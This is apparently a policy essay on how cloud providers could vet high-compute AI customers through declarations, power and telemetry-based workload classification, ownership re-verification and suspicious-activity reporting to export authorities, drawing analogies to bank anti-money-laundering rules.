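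Customers' declarations also become less informative when workloads keep changing. A start-up may abandon one model in March and begin another in April, so a strict declaration would be out of date within weeks. If it has to file an amendment for every change, the provider will soon stop reading them, and a dishonest customer can hide an important change among the routine ones. The provider could, for instance, let the start-up vary its mix of jobs freely but require notice before it trains a model more than twice the declared size or takes on a client outside the declared list. The provider should also distinguish between customers who give notice before a change and those who do so only after being asked about it.

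The threat of punishment won't deter a signer whom the authorities can't reach. In the Aperia case, the accused and the bungalow were both in Singapore, within the authorities' reach. A hired director in Shenzhen faces much less risk because China doesn't extradite its own citizens, and a shell company with no assets has nothing to seize. A provider could require a signature from an officer who lives in a country with a cooperative government, or a guarantee from a parent company with property there.

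The provider could also take a deposit that the customer forfeits if the declaration proves false. A 10 percent deposit on the $70 million contract would be $7 million. Losing that much would worry most start-ups, but a customer backed by a government might treat the loss as part of the cost of the model. Courts in some countries also refuse to enforce forfeiture clauses when the sum is out of proportion to the harm.

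## Ongoing monitoring and periodic re-verification

Monitoring covers what a customer does after the contract starts. Without it, a provider can't compare the customer's declared purpose with how it uses the chips. Re-verification means checking again who the customer is and who owns it.

Ongoing monitoring and periodic re-verification cannot replace each other because they detect different changes. If a company in Shenzhen bought the Canadian start-up next March, the cluster might go on training the same drug model at the same speed, so usage monitoring would not reveal the sale. If the start-up kept its owners but began training a model for an undisclosed client, checking the share register again would not reveal the new work.

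### What the meters can show

To train a large model, a developer splits each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the model should change to fit its share of the data. The chips then pool these results, update the model and start on the next batch. During inference the model doesn't change, so a small group of chips can hold a complete copy and answer requests without exchanging data with other groups.

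These two ways of working look different from the outside. In the appendix to their 2023 comment to BIS, Heim and Egan listed signs a provider could look for. The table gives the main ones, along with a power pattern that later research has studied.

| Measurement | Large training run | Serving a model to users |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and wiring | Thousands of chips in one tightly connected cluster | Small groups, which can be in different data centers |
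| Job length | Weeks or months at a steady load, with irregular interruptions | Continuous, with dips when users are asleep |
| Power | Chips rise and dip together, about once a second | Uneven, with no shared rhythm |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, in repeating bursts across the whole cluster | Mostly within each small group |
| Outside traffic | Little | A constant flow of small messages to many addresses |

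The provider can measure all of this without reading any code or data. Heim and Egan note that Amazon Web Services already looks for customers who are secretly mining cryptocurrency, which shows that a provider can recognize at least one kind of job from outside.

Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of the method in 2024 and called it workload classification. The provider starts with the order, since a customer who wants tens of thousands of chips on a fast network is more likely than others to be planning a large training run. For each type of cluster big enough to matter, the provider collects measurements from jobs of known type. It uses them to set simple cutoffs or to train a classifier, which is software that learns from labeled examples how to sort new jobs. It then runs the classifier on customers' jobs and compares the results with what the customers declared. Staff follow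 up when a result is uncertain.

Heim and colleagues thought it was probably feasible to distinguish large training runs from large-scale inference, but the evidence in 2024 was indirect. The best-known dataset covered more than 3,000 jobs on a research cluster at MIT. Classifiers trained on it could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, which is a different task from distinguishing training from inference. Heim and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the data were tidier than a commercial cloud's would be. They added that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

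### Three experiments from 2026

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings that chips already produce can be used to detect training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. These included 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 other jobs, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. Once a second they recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier correctly identified whether a job was training 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. It did considerably worse on some kinds of disguised training that it had not been trained on.

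The classifier also worked well on chips it had not been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on undisguised jobs on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate. But classifiers trained on just one consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips. A provider that installs a new generation of chips should therefore test its classifier again before relying on it.

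*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables, which gives readings that software can't falsify. The 930 five-second recordings all came from a single H200 and covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. The most distinctive signal was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model, because it was then mostly moving data instead of calculating.

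A meter for a whole building shows much less detail. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data center with one dominant large job and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. Its method looked for the rhythm of the large job as its chips alternated between calculating and exchanging results. If the operator wasn't hiding anything, the method detected at least 96 percent of five-minute stretches of training, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of stretches in which the large job was inference. The meter needed only two readings a second.

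This result could matter to colocation operators, who may see nothing of a tenant's computing except its electricity use. A billing meter that records a total every 15 or 30 minutes would be far too slow, but meters that are fast enough are not unusual. The operator still couldn't tell from the readings who was doing the training.

However, these power readings were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the simulation on published data, but they had to design the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used machines with at most eight chips. Nobody appears to have published a test on a real cluster of thousands of chips, which is the case that matters for high-compute customers. Cloud companies are best placed to run one, and they also have network traffic measurements that none of these classifiers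 used in full.

The error rates also need care. Rahman and Tajdari's main results are for 30-second stretches. A month has 86,400 of those, so if false flags were spread evenly, a 3 percent rate would produce about 2,600 of them for a single honest customer. More likely, most of the false flags would fall on a few honest customers with unusual jobs. Kimpson and colleagues' 1 percent rate is for five-minute stretches and comes to about three false alarms a day. When they combined the evidence from successive stretches, 2,000 simulated days without a large training run produced three false alarms in total. A provider should also combine evidence over time and act only on a pattern that lasts for hours or days.

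Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every training run, and a provider to prefer fewer so that it doesn't bother legitimate customers. If a rule required monitoring but set no minimum sensitivity, a provider could choose a setting that almost never raised an alarm.

### Reinforcement learning and confidential computing

Workload classification depends on training and inference being separate activities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers get more out of inference and fine-tuning, and that training and inference may become harder to tell apart from outside.

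Reinforcement learning already mixes training and inference. A model attempts a problem many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the time. Reinforcement learning can also be a large part of training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into the initial training.

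If a customer training a model uses 3,000 chips to generate attempts and 1,000 to update the model, a classifier that judged each chip separately would correctly label three-quarters of the chips as running inference. The periodic signal that Kimpson and colleagues look for might be completely absent from those chips.

The provider could also look for signs of reinforcement learning across the whole cluster. In reinforcement learning, the chips that update the model must keep sending new versions to the chips that generate text, and most of that text stays inside the cluster instead of going to users. Together, these would be fairly good signs. But a company that uses one model to write training data for another would also keep the text inside, and some reinforcement learning sends traffic outside because the model browses the web. Until someone tests these signs on real clusters, the provider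 will learn more by asking the customer whether it is updating a model.

For some purposes the distinction hardly matters. The remote-access rule, for instance, applies to training and inference alike.

Confidential computing causes a different problem. It uses encryption or other hardware protections to prevent whoever operates the machine from reading the memory a job is using. Nvidia has offered it on data-center AI chips since the H100. A hospital could use it to run a model on patient records without trusting the cloud company's staff.

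Most of the classification methods above never look at memory contents, so they still partly work under confidential computing. The provider knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, and it can measure electricity use and the volume of network traffic. But in Nvidia's full confidential mode, the chip also turns off its performance counters, which record in detail what it is doing, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. On some large rentals, the customer controls the operating system even without confidential computing, so the provider can't assume it will get the readings Rahman and Tajdari used. It may have to rely on sensors in the servers' power supplies and on its own network equipment.

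The same technology could eventually give the provider better evidence. A chip with these features can produce a signed statement of what software is running on it. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, customers could use this to prove a particular fact about a job without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed design, FlexHEG, that would also let a chip's user prove that certain operations did not happen. A customer that had declared only inference could then show that it hadn't trained anything. FlexHEG is still at an early stage of design, and a provider can't order it today.

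### When declared inference looks like training

Suppose a Dutch company rents 2,000 H100s for six months and declares that it will use them to run a customer-service assistant for European shops. For five weeks, the load rises in the morning and falls at night. In the sixth week, 1,600 of the chips begin running at a nearly constant load around the clock, and their power draw rises and falls together about once a second. These chips exchange a lot of data with each other, but very little data leaves the cluster.

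The provider can first estimate how long the job will take. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,600 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^22 operations a day. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model that the Canadian start-up declared would take about 115 days to train, so the provider probably has time to ask questions before the job finishes.

There are several innocent explanations:

- The company may be processing a large backlog, such as five years of old customer emails. Kimpson and colleagues warn that this kind of bulk inference can have a training-like rhythm, as can a group of servers that does nothing but read users' prompts.
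- It may be fine-tuning its assistant on recent conversations without realizing that this counts as training.
- Its engineers, or the provider's own, may be running stress tests after replacing network equipment.
- The classifier may simply be wrong, perhaps because the company has installed new software.

There is also a less comfortable possibility in which the customer is still innocent: a thief may have taken over its account.

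A flag from even a good classifier is weak evidence on its own. If 1 in 100 customers who declare only inference is actually training, then with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, about a quarter of the flagged customers would be training, and some of those would just be fine-tuning their own product.

The provider should therefore begin with its own records. It can check whether anyone did maintenance that week, whether the network measurements agree with the power readings, and who started the job and from where. An engineer can then call a known contact at the company and ask what the job is, whether it changes a model, who it is for and when it will end. An honest customer's engineers should be able to answer within a day, because someone had to set up the job to run on 1,600 chips.

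The provider can also ask for evidence that reveals little confidential information. The company could supply a log showing when the job started and which program it ran, with client names blacked out. If the job is processing old emails, the company can report how many there are and how many it has finished, so the provider can check whether the job ends when it should.

If the company says it is fine-tuning its own assistant, it can amend its declaration and continue. If it is training a model for somebody else, the provider needs the client's name and must check the client too. The 1,600 chips total about 25 million TPP, more than twice the remote-access rule's threshold, so the work could need a BIS license if the client is from a restricted country. Even before that rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated supplying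 cloud companies with chips to train models for companies headquartered in China as a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List.

The engineers should pass a flagged case to the compliance staff only if the company won't say whom the job is for, if its answer involves a restricted country, or if its explanation contradicts the measurements. For example, the company might say that it is processing emails when the cluster has taken in almost no new data for a month. A manager who doesn't earn a commission on the account should then decide what to do. The provider should set the customer a deadline of a few days to answer, because the job continues in the meantime.

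### Monitoring by a possible competitor

The three largest cloud companies also build AI models. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. An AI developer might reasonably object to a monitoring duty that gave its competitor a reason to study its work.

The provider could learn valuable information about a rival without reading any of its code. Suppose a rival's 50,000-chip job stops after three months and its inference traffic starts to climb a few weeks later. The provider could estimate how much the rival had spent on its new model, guess when it would launch and see how quickly users were adopting it. Frequent restarts might suggest that the training was going badly.

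More detailed measurements can reveal more about a customer. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights (the learned numbers) of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that collecting and analyzing some measurements from inside machines could expose details of a customer's data. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving, which is fair for code and data. But the readings are meant to show when a company is training a model, which competitors would also want to know.

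Cloud companies already have most of this information because they need it for billing and repairs, so a ban on monitoring wouldn't remove the risk. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information. But a file that identifies a 92-day training run and is kept for years is more dangerous than a record of power use that engineers delete after a week.

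As safeguards, Heim and Egan propose limiting monitoring to abstract measurements that providers already have, which the government and industry would choose together. They also suggest that information flow only from companies to the government, to reduce the antitrust risk. Heim and colleagues would have providers state in their terms of service what they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. They also point out that providers already audit employees' access to customer data.

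These are sensible, but none directly prevents the provider's own AI team from seeing the results. A stronger rule would keep the measurements in a separate compliance unit and ban any use of them for competing products. The European Commission got Amazon to agree to a similar ban in 2022, after accusing it of using private data about independent sellers on its marketplace to help its own retail business. An independent trustee monitors whether Amazon complies.

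The provider can also collect less data. The accuracy of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier barely fell when they reduced the number of readings by a factor of 256. In most cases the compliance unit needs to know only whether a job matches its declaration, so it could delete the detailed readings after a few weeks unless a case was open. An outside auditor could run the classifier and report only mismatches to the provider, but the auditor would then be another company with access to customers' confidential information.

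A developer that still isn't satisfied can rent from a neocloud that doesn't build models. Even then, it should ask who the neocloud's investors and other large customers are.

### How often to ask again who the customer is

Banks review existing customers on a fixed cycle or after an event that suggests something has changed.

Under Article 26 of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which will apply from July 2027, a bank must update its information on high-risk customers at least once a year and on all others at least every five years. It must also review the information when a customer's relevant circumstances change or when it learns a relevant new fact about the customer.

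US rules require banks to monitor their customers and update customer information according to risk. FinCEN has said that the rules don't require updates on a fixed schedule. A bank normally updates a customer's information in response to something it notices. Many US banks have nevertheless adopted their own cycles, often one year for high-risk customers and three or five years for the rest.

A yearly review is reasonable for a bank account that may stay open for 20 years, but too infrequent for a large training run. Suppose the Canadian start-up's provider reviews its ownership once a year, and a Chinese company buys the start-up at a random moment between reviews. The provider will find out six months later on average, and up to a year later at worst.

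Suppose the new owner starts a 90-day training run on the day of the purchase. If reviews are annual, the chance that the next one falls within those 90 days is 90/365, or about 25 percent. Even then, the run will on average be half finished. The table repeats the calculation for other review intervals and assumes that every review discovers the change.

| Time between reviews | Average delay in finding the new owner | Chance of a review during the 90-day run | Average share of the run still to come |
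|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2.5 years | 5% | 2% |
| One year | 6 months | 25% | 12% |
| Six months | 3 months | 49% | 25% |
| Three months | 6 to 7 weeks | 99% | 49% |
| One month | 2 weeks | 100% | 83% |

In the last column, a run that finishes before the review counts as having nothing left. This column is the most useful for judging how well a review works as prevention. On average, an annual review would come early enough to affect only an eighth of the run. It could still give investigators a useful record or stop the next run.

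Reviewing more often is affordable. At the highest estimate in the banks' survey, $4,500 per review, four full reviews a year would cost $18,000 on a $70 million contract. Most of them needn't be full reviews, since software can compare a register entry with last month's copy for almost nothing. But a register won't show a change until the company files it.

Event triggers can be faster, and the most obvious one is a new owner. The provider's contract can require the customer to give notice before a sale of the company closes, and many commercial contracts already have a change-of-control clause that lets one side end the deal if the other gets a new owner. A company that intends to conceal the sale won't give notice, so the provider also needs its own sources. For instance, anyone can ask Britain's Companies House to email them whenever a particular company files a document.

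The provider could ask for notice of an ownership change only when an investor crosses a stated percentage, gains the right to appoint a director or comes from a restricted country. Start-ups issue shares to employees all the time, and a review after every issue would make the important changes hard to spot.

A new subsidiary is easier to miss, because the contracting customer and its owners stay the same. If the Canadian start-up opened a subsidiary headquartered in Shenzhen and gave the engineers there access to the cluster, the subsidiary would count as a restricted-country company under the remote-access rule even though its parent was Canadian. The start-up might never think to tell the provider. The provider could require approval before a new affiliate's staff get accounts, and it could ask the customer about logins from a new country.

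A jump in capacity is the most dependable trigger because the customer can't get more chips without asking. The provider also has the most leverage then, since it can withhold the new capacity until the customer answers its questions. Heim and Egan proposed warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of a compute threshold, so that the provider could finish its checks before the customer crossed it. The provider would end access for any customer that reached the threshold before the checks were finished. With the remote-access rule's threshold of 758 H100s, the warnings would come at about 380 and 610.

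A change in how a customer uses its compute is the trigger for re-verification that depends on monitoring, as in the Dutch company's case. Such a change matters legally because the remote-access rule requires a foreign data center to get BIS's permission before it begins a restricted use. An annual review would come too late.

It makes sense to re-verify high-compute customers mainly when certain events occur, and to use a fixed schedule to catch changes those events miss. The provider could check ownership again before each new reservation of chips, search the registers automatically every month and do a full review once a year. If reservations last 90 days, the start-up's new owner could use at most the rest of the current one before the provider checked again.

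Each review should also look at information the provider didn't have at the start, such as a year of payments from the customer's bank accounts, newly filed financial statements or the names of the people who have been logging in.

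## Reporting customers to the authorities

If a provider finds something troubling through its monitoring or yearly review, the government usually finds out only if somebody reports it. A duty to report can take three forms.

- A routine report covers every customer above a set line, whether or not anything looks wrong. American banks file one when a customer deals in more than $10,000 of cash in a day.
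- An event report follows a listed act, such as a large training run, which the 2024 customer-identification proposal would have made reportable for some foreign customers.
- A suspicion report depends on the judgment of whoever files it. The best-known example is the suspicious activity report (SAR) that US banks send to the Treasury.

For the Canadian start-up with 4,000 H100s, the provider might file a routine report every quarter with the start-up's name, ultimate parent and chip count. It would file an event report when the start-up began training a model above a stated size, and a suspicion report if, say, people in Shenzhen began logging in to the cluster and the start-up wouldn't explain who they were.

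Routine and event reports need little more than a clear definition and an accurate meter. Suspicion reports are harder to get right, as banks have found.

### How a bank reports a suspicion

The rule for banks, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions of at least $5,000, individually or combined. A bank must file a report if it suspects that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or if a transaction makes no sense for that customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. Attempted transactions count, so a bank may still report a customer who leaves when asked about the source of the money.

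The bank must file the report within 30 days of first noticing the relevant facts, or within 60 if it has no suspect at that point. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The report goes to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that wrote the ownership rules for banks, and the bank keeps the supporting papers for five years.

The bank must keep the report secret, including from the customer, and may not reveal anything that would show the report exists. If it receives a subpoena for a report, it must refuse to produce it and tell FinCEN. In return, the law protects the bank from lawsuits over its reports, including those it files voluntarily.

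Some bank staff were unsure how much they could say to a customer they had reported. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* describes a joint statement from FinCEN and the bank regulators on 2 September 2026. Under that statement, a bank may ask the customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the funds. It may also explain that it closed an account over suspicious activity, as long as it doesn't reveal the report.

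Each report goes into a database that 464 agencies can search, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A tax investigator looking into a restaurant owner can search for the owner's name and find a report that a bank filed three years earlier. FinCEN also looks for patterns across banks. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* reports that FinCEN used SARs to identify about $9 billion of suspected Iranian transactions in 2024, which formed a network that no single bank could have seen in full.

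### What millions of reports achieve

FinCEN counted 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the 2025 totals probably differ because they were counted differently. Even the lower total is more than 11,000 reports a day.

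Investigators clearly use these reports. According to FinCEN, in 88.6 percent of the criminal cases that the Internal Revenue Service opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject was linked to at least one SAR, cash report or similar filing. About 12 percent of its investigations started from such a filing, usually a SAR. The FBI linked SARs or cash reports to 39 percent of its active investigations into complex financial crime, but to only 15 percent of those into international terrorism.

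These figures give the share of cases that involve a report, but they don't show what share of reports are useful. FinCEN's breakdown of five FBI programs lists about 20,000 SARs on the bureau's subjects, or 0.4 percent of the year's filings. The share that helps somebody must be higher, because other agencies also use the reports and an old one can become valuable later, but FinCEN's review doesn't give it. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4 percent of its SARs. That measure is also imperfect, because an agent can read a report without contacting the bank.

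The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 2020 that 72 percent of staff at six law enforcement agencies had used the banks' reports in recent investigations. In 2022, however, it urged the Justice Department to improve its statistics on what the reports contributed. In 2024 it found that agencies using FinCEN's search tool had looked at only about 5 percent of a decade's routine cash reports.

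GAO found that complying with all the anti-money-laundering rules cost each of the 11 banks it studied between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. Regulators and banks disagree about how long a single SAR takes. FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a typical one took about two hours, while the Bank Policy Institute has said more than 20.

The government has started to ease the burden. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they didn't have to file a suspicious activity report merely because a customer's cash transactions came close to $10,000, or record why they decided not to file. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering programs, under which bank supervisors would consult FinCEN before taking significant action against a bank (Mondaq, *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*). FinCEN also accepts that no institution can detect and report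 every potentially illicit transaction (National Law Review, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*).

The overhaul does not change the SAR itself. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), changes to SARs are among the reforms that still need attention, and the real test is whether banks submit better reports. In late October the overhaul was still a proposal, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

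### Why banks report too much

Banks can be fined heavily for missing a criminal but are almost never penalized for reporting an innocent customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them on TD Bank, whose failures included not reporting suspicious transactions. Banks therefore file reports to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive filing.

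The economist Előd Takáts modeled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and privately estimates how likely each one is to be money laundering. The government can't investigate every transaction, so it relies on the bank's reports to decide which ones to investigate. If it later discovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it can't tell whether the bank was careless or made a reasonable judgment, so it fines the bank either way.

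In a simplified version, the bank files a report whenever

chance of laundering × fine for missing it > cost of a report

Suppose a report costs a bank $500 and the fine for failing to report laundering is $5 million. The bank will report anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being laundering. If the government only has time for cases with at least a 1 in 20 chance, most of the reports will waste its time. At the extreme, the bank reports every transaction, which doesn't help the government choose which ones to investigate. The bank then has no reason to pay for monitoring, because it would file the same reports whatever it found.

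Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, either a $10,000 fine or a cost of $250,000 per report would move the bank's cutoff to 1 in 20. But with no fine, the bank would stop looking for laundering. As evidence for the model, Takáts pointed to the United States after 2001, when fines and reports rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell. Much else changed in American law enforcement in those years, so the figures are consistent with the model but don't prove it.

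A cloud provider's incentives could be the reverse of a bank's. A typical bank loses little if one customer leaves, but the start-up's provider could lose a $70 million contract. If there is a 1 percent chance that the start-up learns of a report and cancels, reporting costs the provider an expected $700,000 in revenue. With the same $5 million fine, the provider would file only when it thought the chance of wrongdoing was above 14 percent. A neocloud that depends on a single customer might never file, so regulators who copied Takáts's remedies could make the problem worse.

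### A suspicion report for compute

The government-written "high-risk" profile that Egan and Heim proposed would be easy to apply, but it would also catch many honest companies. The bank rule has a better test, because the bank examines the facts first and reports only what it can't explain. Applied to compute, that test might require a report when:

- the provider has reason to think that the real owner or user is someone it may not serve, and the customer's answers don't settle the matter;
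- the customer seems to have split an order to stay below a threshold;
- the usage contradicts the customer's declared purpose, and the customer can't or won't explain why;
- an applicant withdraws after the provider asks about its owners or clients.

Under this list, the provider would report the Dutch company whose chips suddenly seemed to be training a model if the company refused to name the client behind the job, but not if its logs showed a backlog of customer emails. The last item matters because an applicant that withdraws can try another provider, which won't know what happened. Some honest applicants also withdraw, perhaps because they have found a lower price, so the report should record what the provider asked and when the applicant withdrew.

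The $5,000 trigger for bank reports would be too low to be useful for cloud providers. At $2 per chip-hour, $5,000 rents about three and a half chips for a month, far below any high-compute threshold.

The 30-day deadline is too long. In 30 days, the Dutch company's 1,600 chips could complete about a quarter of the training for the 70-billion-parameter model in the start-up's declaration. A better rule would give the provider a week to report after the customer failed to explain itself, and require a phone call the same day if training was under way. The provider wouldn't need the extra 30 days that banks get to identify a suspect, because it always has a contract with somebody, even if that party isn't the real user.

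Secrecy would be fairly easy to keep if the provider asked every customer with unexplained usage the same questions, since being asked wouldn't then reveal that a report might follow. Routine and event reports don't need secrecy, so a provider can tell its customers in the contract that it will file them.

Providers would also want protection from lawsuits, because a customer with a $70 million contract can afford to sue. Congress would have to grant it. But protecting every report would also protect a cloud company that reported a rival AI developer just to cause trouble. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only reports made in good faith by a compliance unit separate from the provider's AI business.

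Which agency should receive a report depends on what the provider suspects. BIS can investigate a hidden Chinese parent and put the company on the Entity List, but it has little reason to follow an American company training a model in Virginia. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and is better placed to judge whether a training run is worrying, but it has no power to compel anyone. FinCEN has the database and experience to handle reports, but no experience with chips. It would be simplest for BIS to receive the reports and pass technical questions to the Center, with a small staff trained for the purpose. Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to build up its expertise by designing the scheme with industry.

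Banks get mostly general feedback on the reports they file. FinCEN publishes advisories and trend analyses, holds meetings with banks and police, and gives awards to investigators who made good use of the reports. The 37 successful prosecutions nominated for those awards in fiscal 2025 had drawn on 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, but a bank can't learn from those totals which of its own reports were useful. BIS could reply to every compute report within a month, saying that it had no concerns, that the provider should keep watching the customer, or that an investigator would call. Over time, providers would learn what BIS finds useful. BIS would sometimes have to give a noncommittal answer to avoid exposing an investigation.

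BIS could also give providers names to check, for example by asking every large provider whether it serves any of 20 suspected front companies. Banks already answer similar requests from law enforcement, which come through FinCEN. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies produced 64,259 matches. Providers wouldn't need to form their own suspicions, but the requests would find only companies that BIS had already heard of.

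### Hundreds of customers instead of millions

The volume of reports would be much less of a problem in a scheme for high-compute customers. Suppose there are 400 of them, each renting from two providers, and every provider, fearing fines, reports every customer once a year. BIS would receive 800 reports, or about three per working day, which a small team could read. The reports would no longer show which customers worried the providers most, but they would give BIS a complete list of customers, much as routine reports would.

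A small share of reports can also cover most of the relevant activity. In a FinCEN analysis of suspected human smuggling, banks and similar institutions filed about 3 percent of the reports, but those reports accounted for 61 percent of the money, according to Orrick (2026). Compute is probably at least as concentrated, because a few companies operate most of the large clusters.

The small numbers make it harder to learn from experience. If the reports exposed 3 concealed owners a year, BIS would have 15 known cases after five years, and an individual provider might see one case in a decade. Suppose 12 of the 15 had refused to name their lenders. With so few cases, the true share among concealers of this kind could be anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent, so BIS would not know how strong a warning sign a refusal is. The 15 would also include only the concealers who got caught, and the others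 may behave differently.

On balance, the small population is an advantage, provided nobody runs the scheme like a bank's transaction-monitoring software. Experienced analysts can read 800 files one by one and borrow warning signs from the more numerous chip-smuggling cases. BIS could also test providers by having a front company with a hidden owner apply for 1,000 chips, then checking whether the provider noticed and reported it. Twenty such tests a year would reveal more about providers' reporting than several years of waiting for real cases, though the results would depend on how realistic the front companies were.

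### Legal limits on telling the government

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars American cloud providers that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving a US government body records about a customer, unless an exception applies. SIIA cited the act in objecting to the 2024 proposal.

One exception allows disclosure with the customer's consent, which a provider could obtain in any new high-compute contract. Another covers emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Officials can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment details, and type and length of service. For most other records, including detailed usage logs, they need at least a court order based on specific facts about a criminal investigation. Subpoenas and court orders are suited to investigating one customer, not to collecting a quarterly list of all customers.

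The act restricts disclosure to American government bodies much more than disclosure to private companies. A data center can therefore give records of its customer checks to its chip supplier, and the supplier can give them to BIS because it isn't the customer's cloud provider. The remote-access rule seems to avoid the problem by working through suppliers, whether or not BIS planned it. A direct reporting duty for American providers would be safest if Congress wrote an exception for it. The Commerce Department might argue that its emergency powers already let it demand the records, but no court appears to have decided whether those powers override the act.

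The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches probably protects customers less than the statute does. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no constitutional privacy interest in the bank's records of his account. A company probably has no such interest in its cloud provider's invoices either, though a court might well treat the company's code and data differently.

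Providers have rights over their own records, however. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar websites to hand over data on their hosts every month, finding that it was likely an unreasonable search of the companies' records. Requiring a monthly list of high-compute customers would be similar, but much narrower. The Supreme Court has long allowed agencies to require reports from companies if the demand is relevant and not too broad. A one-page list of customers and chip counts would be easier to defend than a copy of every power reading.

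Contracts can also prevent reporting. Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, which would cover a mandatory report but perhaps not a voluntary one. For a Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant, a request from its American chip supplier may not count as a legal requirement in Malaysia. BIS noticed a related obstacle in chipmaking, where contracts could stop a factory from analyzing a customer's confidential design files.

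Foreign privacy laws mostly protect individuals, so a Dutch data center could report a company's name and chip count with little difficulty. The director's home address and passport number are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and an order from an American agency does not by itself justify sending them abroad. China's Data Security Law goes further and forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval. A Chinese customer could truthfully tell its provider that it wasn't allowed to answer, but if the data center then couldn't answer its supplier, that would still be a red flag under the remote-access rule.

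### Routine reports that exist or are on the way

BIS (2025) already requires quarterly reports from foundries, the factories that make chips other companies have designed. BIS worried that a designer might understate a chip's performance to send it to China without a license. It put the duty on foundries because very few can make advanced AI chips, and those few serve many more designers.

BIS exempted 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Amazon, from these reports and asked foundries to report on other designers from Taiwan and friendly countries. The foundry gives each designer's name, address and contact, the chips it sold them and how many, and a completed vetting form. The questions on the form cover whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on a US screening list, and whether there are warning signs such as an unusually high price. An unexplained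 "yes" to any question is a red flag that the foundry must look into before going ahead.

Designers can leave the reporting system by applying for approved status. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from April to 31 December 2026, and BIS expected the extra time to add about 20 approved designers. The reports therefore concentrate on companies that the government hasn't yet vetted. A compute scheme meant to find hidden owners could copy this exemption, but one meant to give early warning of frontier AI would lose reports on the best-known companies, which are the customers the government would most want to follow.

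The remote-access rule added monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exporter files them, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. According to National Law Review, each report must list the parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the next month, so an exporter that ships on the last day of the month may have only a day to file.

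If an American hyperscaler receives 5,000 chips in Johor, BIS will learn about the hyperscaler and the chips. It will learn about a tenant that rents 3,000 of them only if a tenant counts as an "additional end user", which is unclear from law firms' summaries. The exporter may not know who the tenants are, and the tenants may change the following week.

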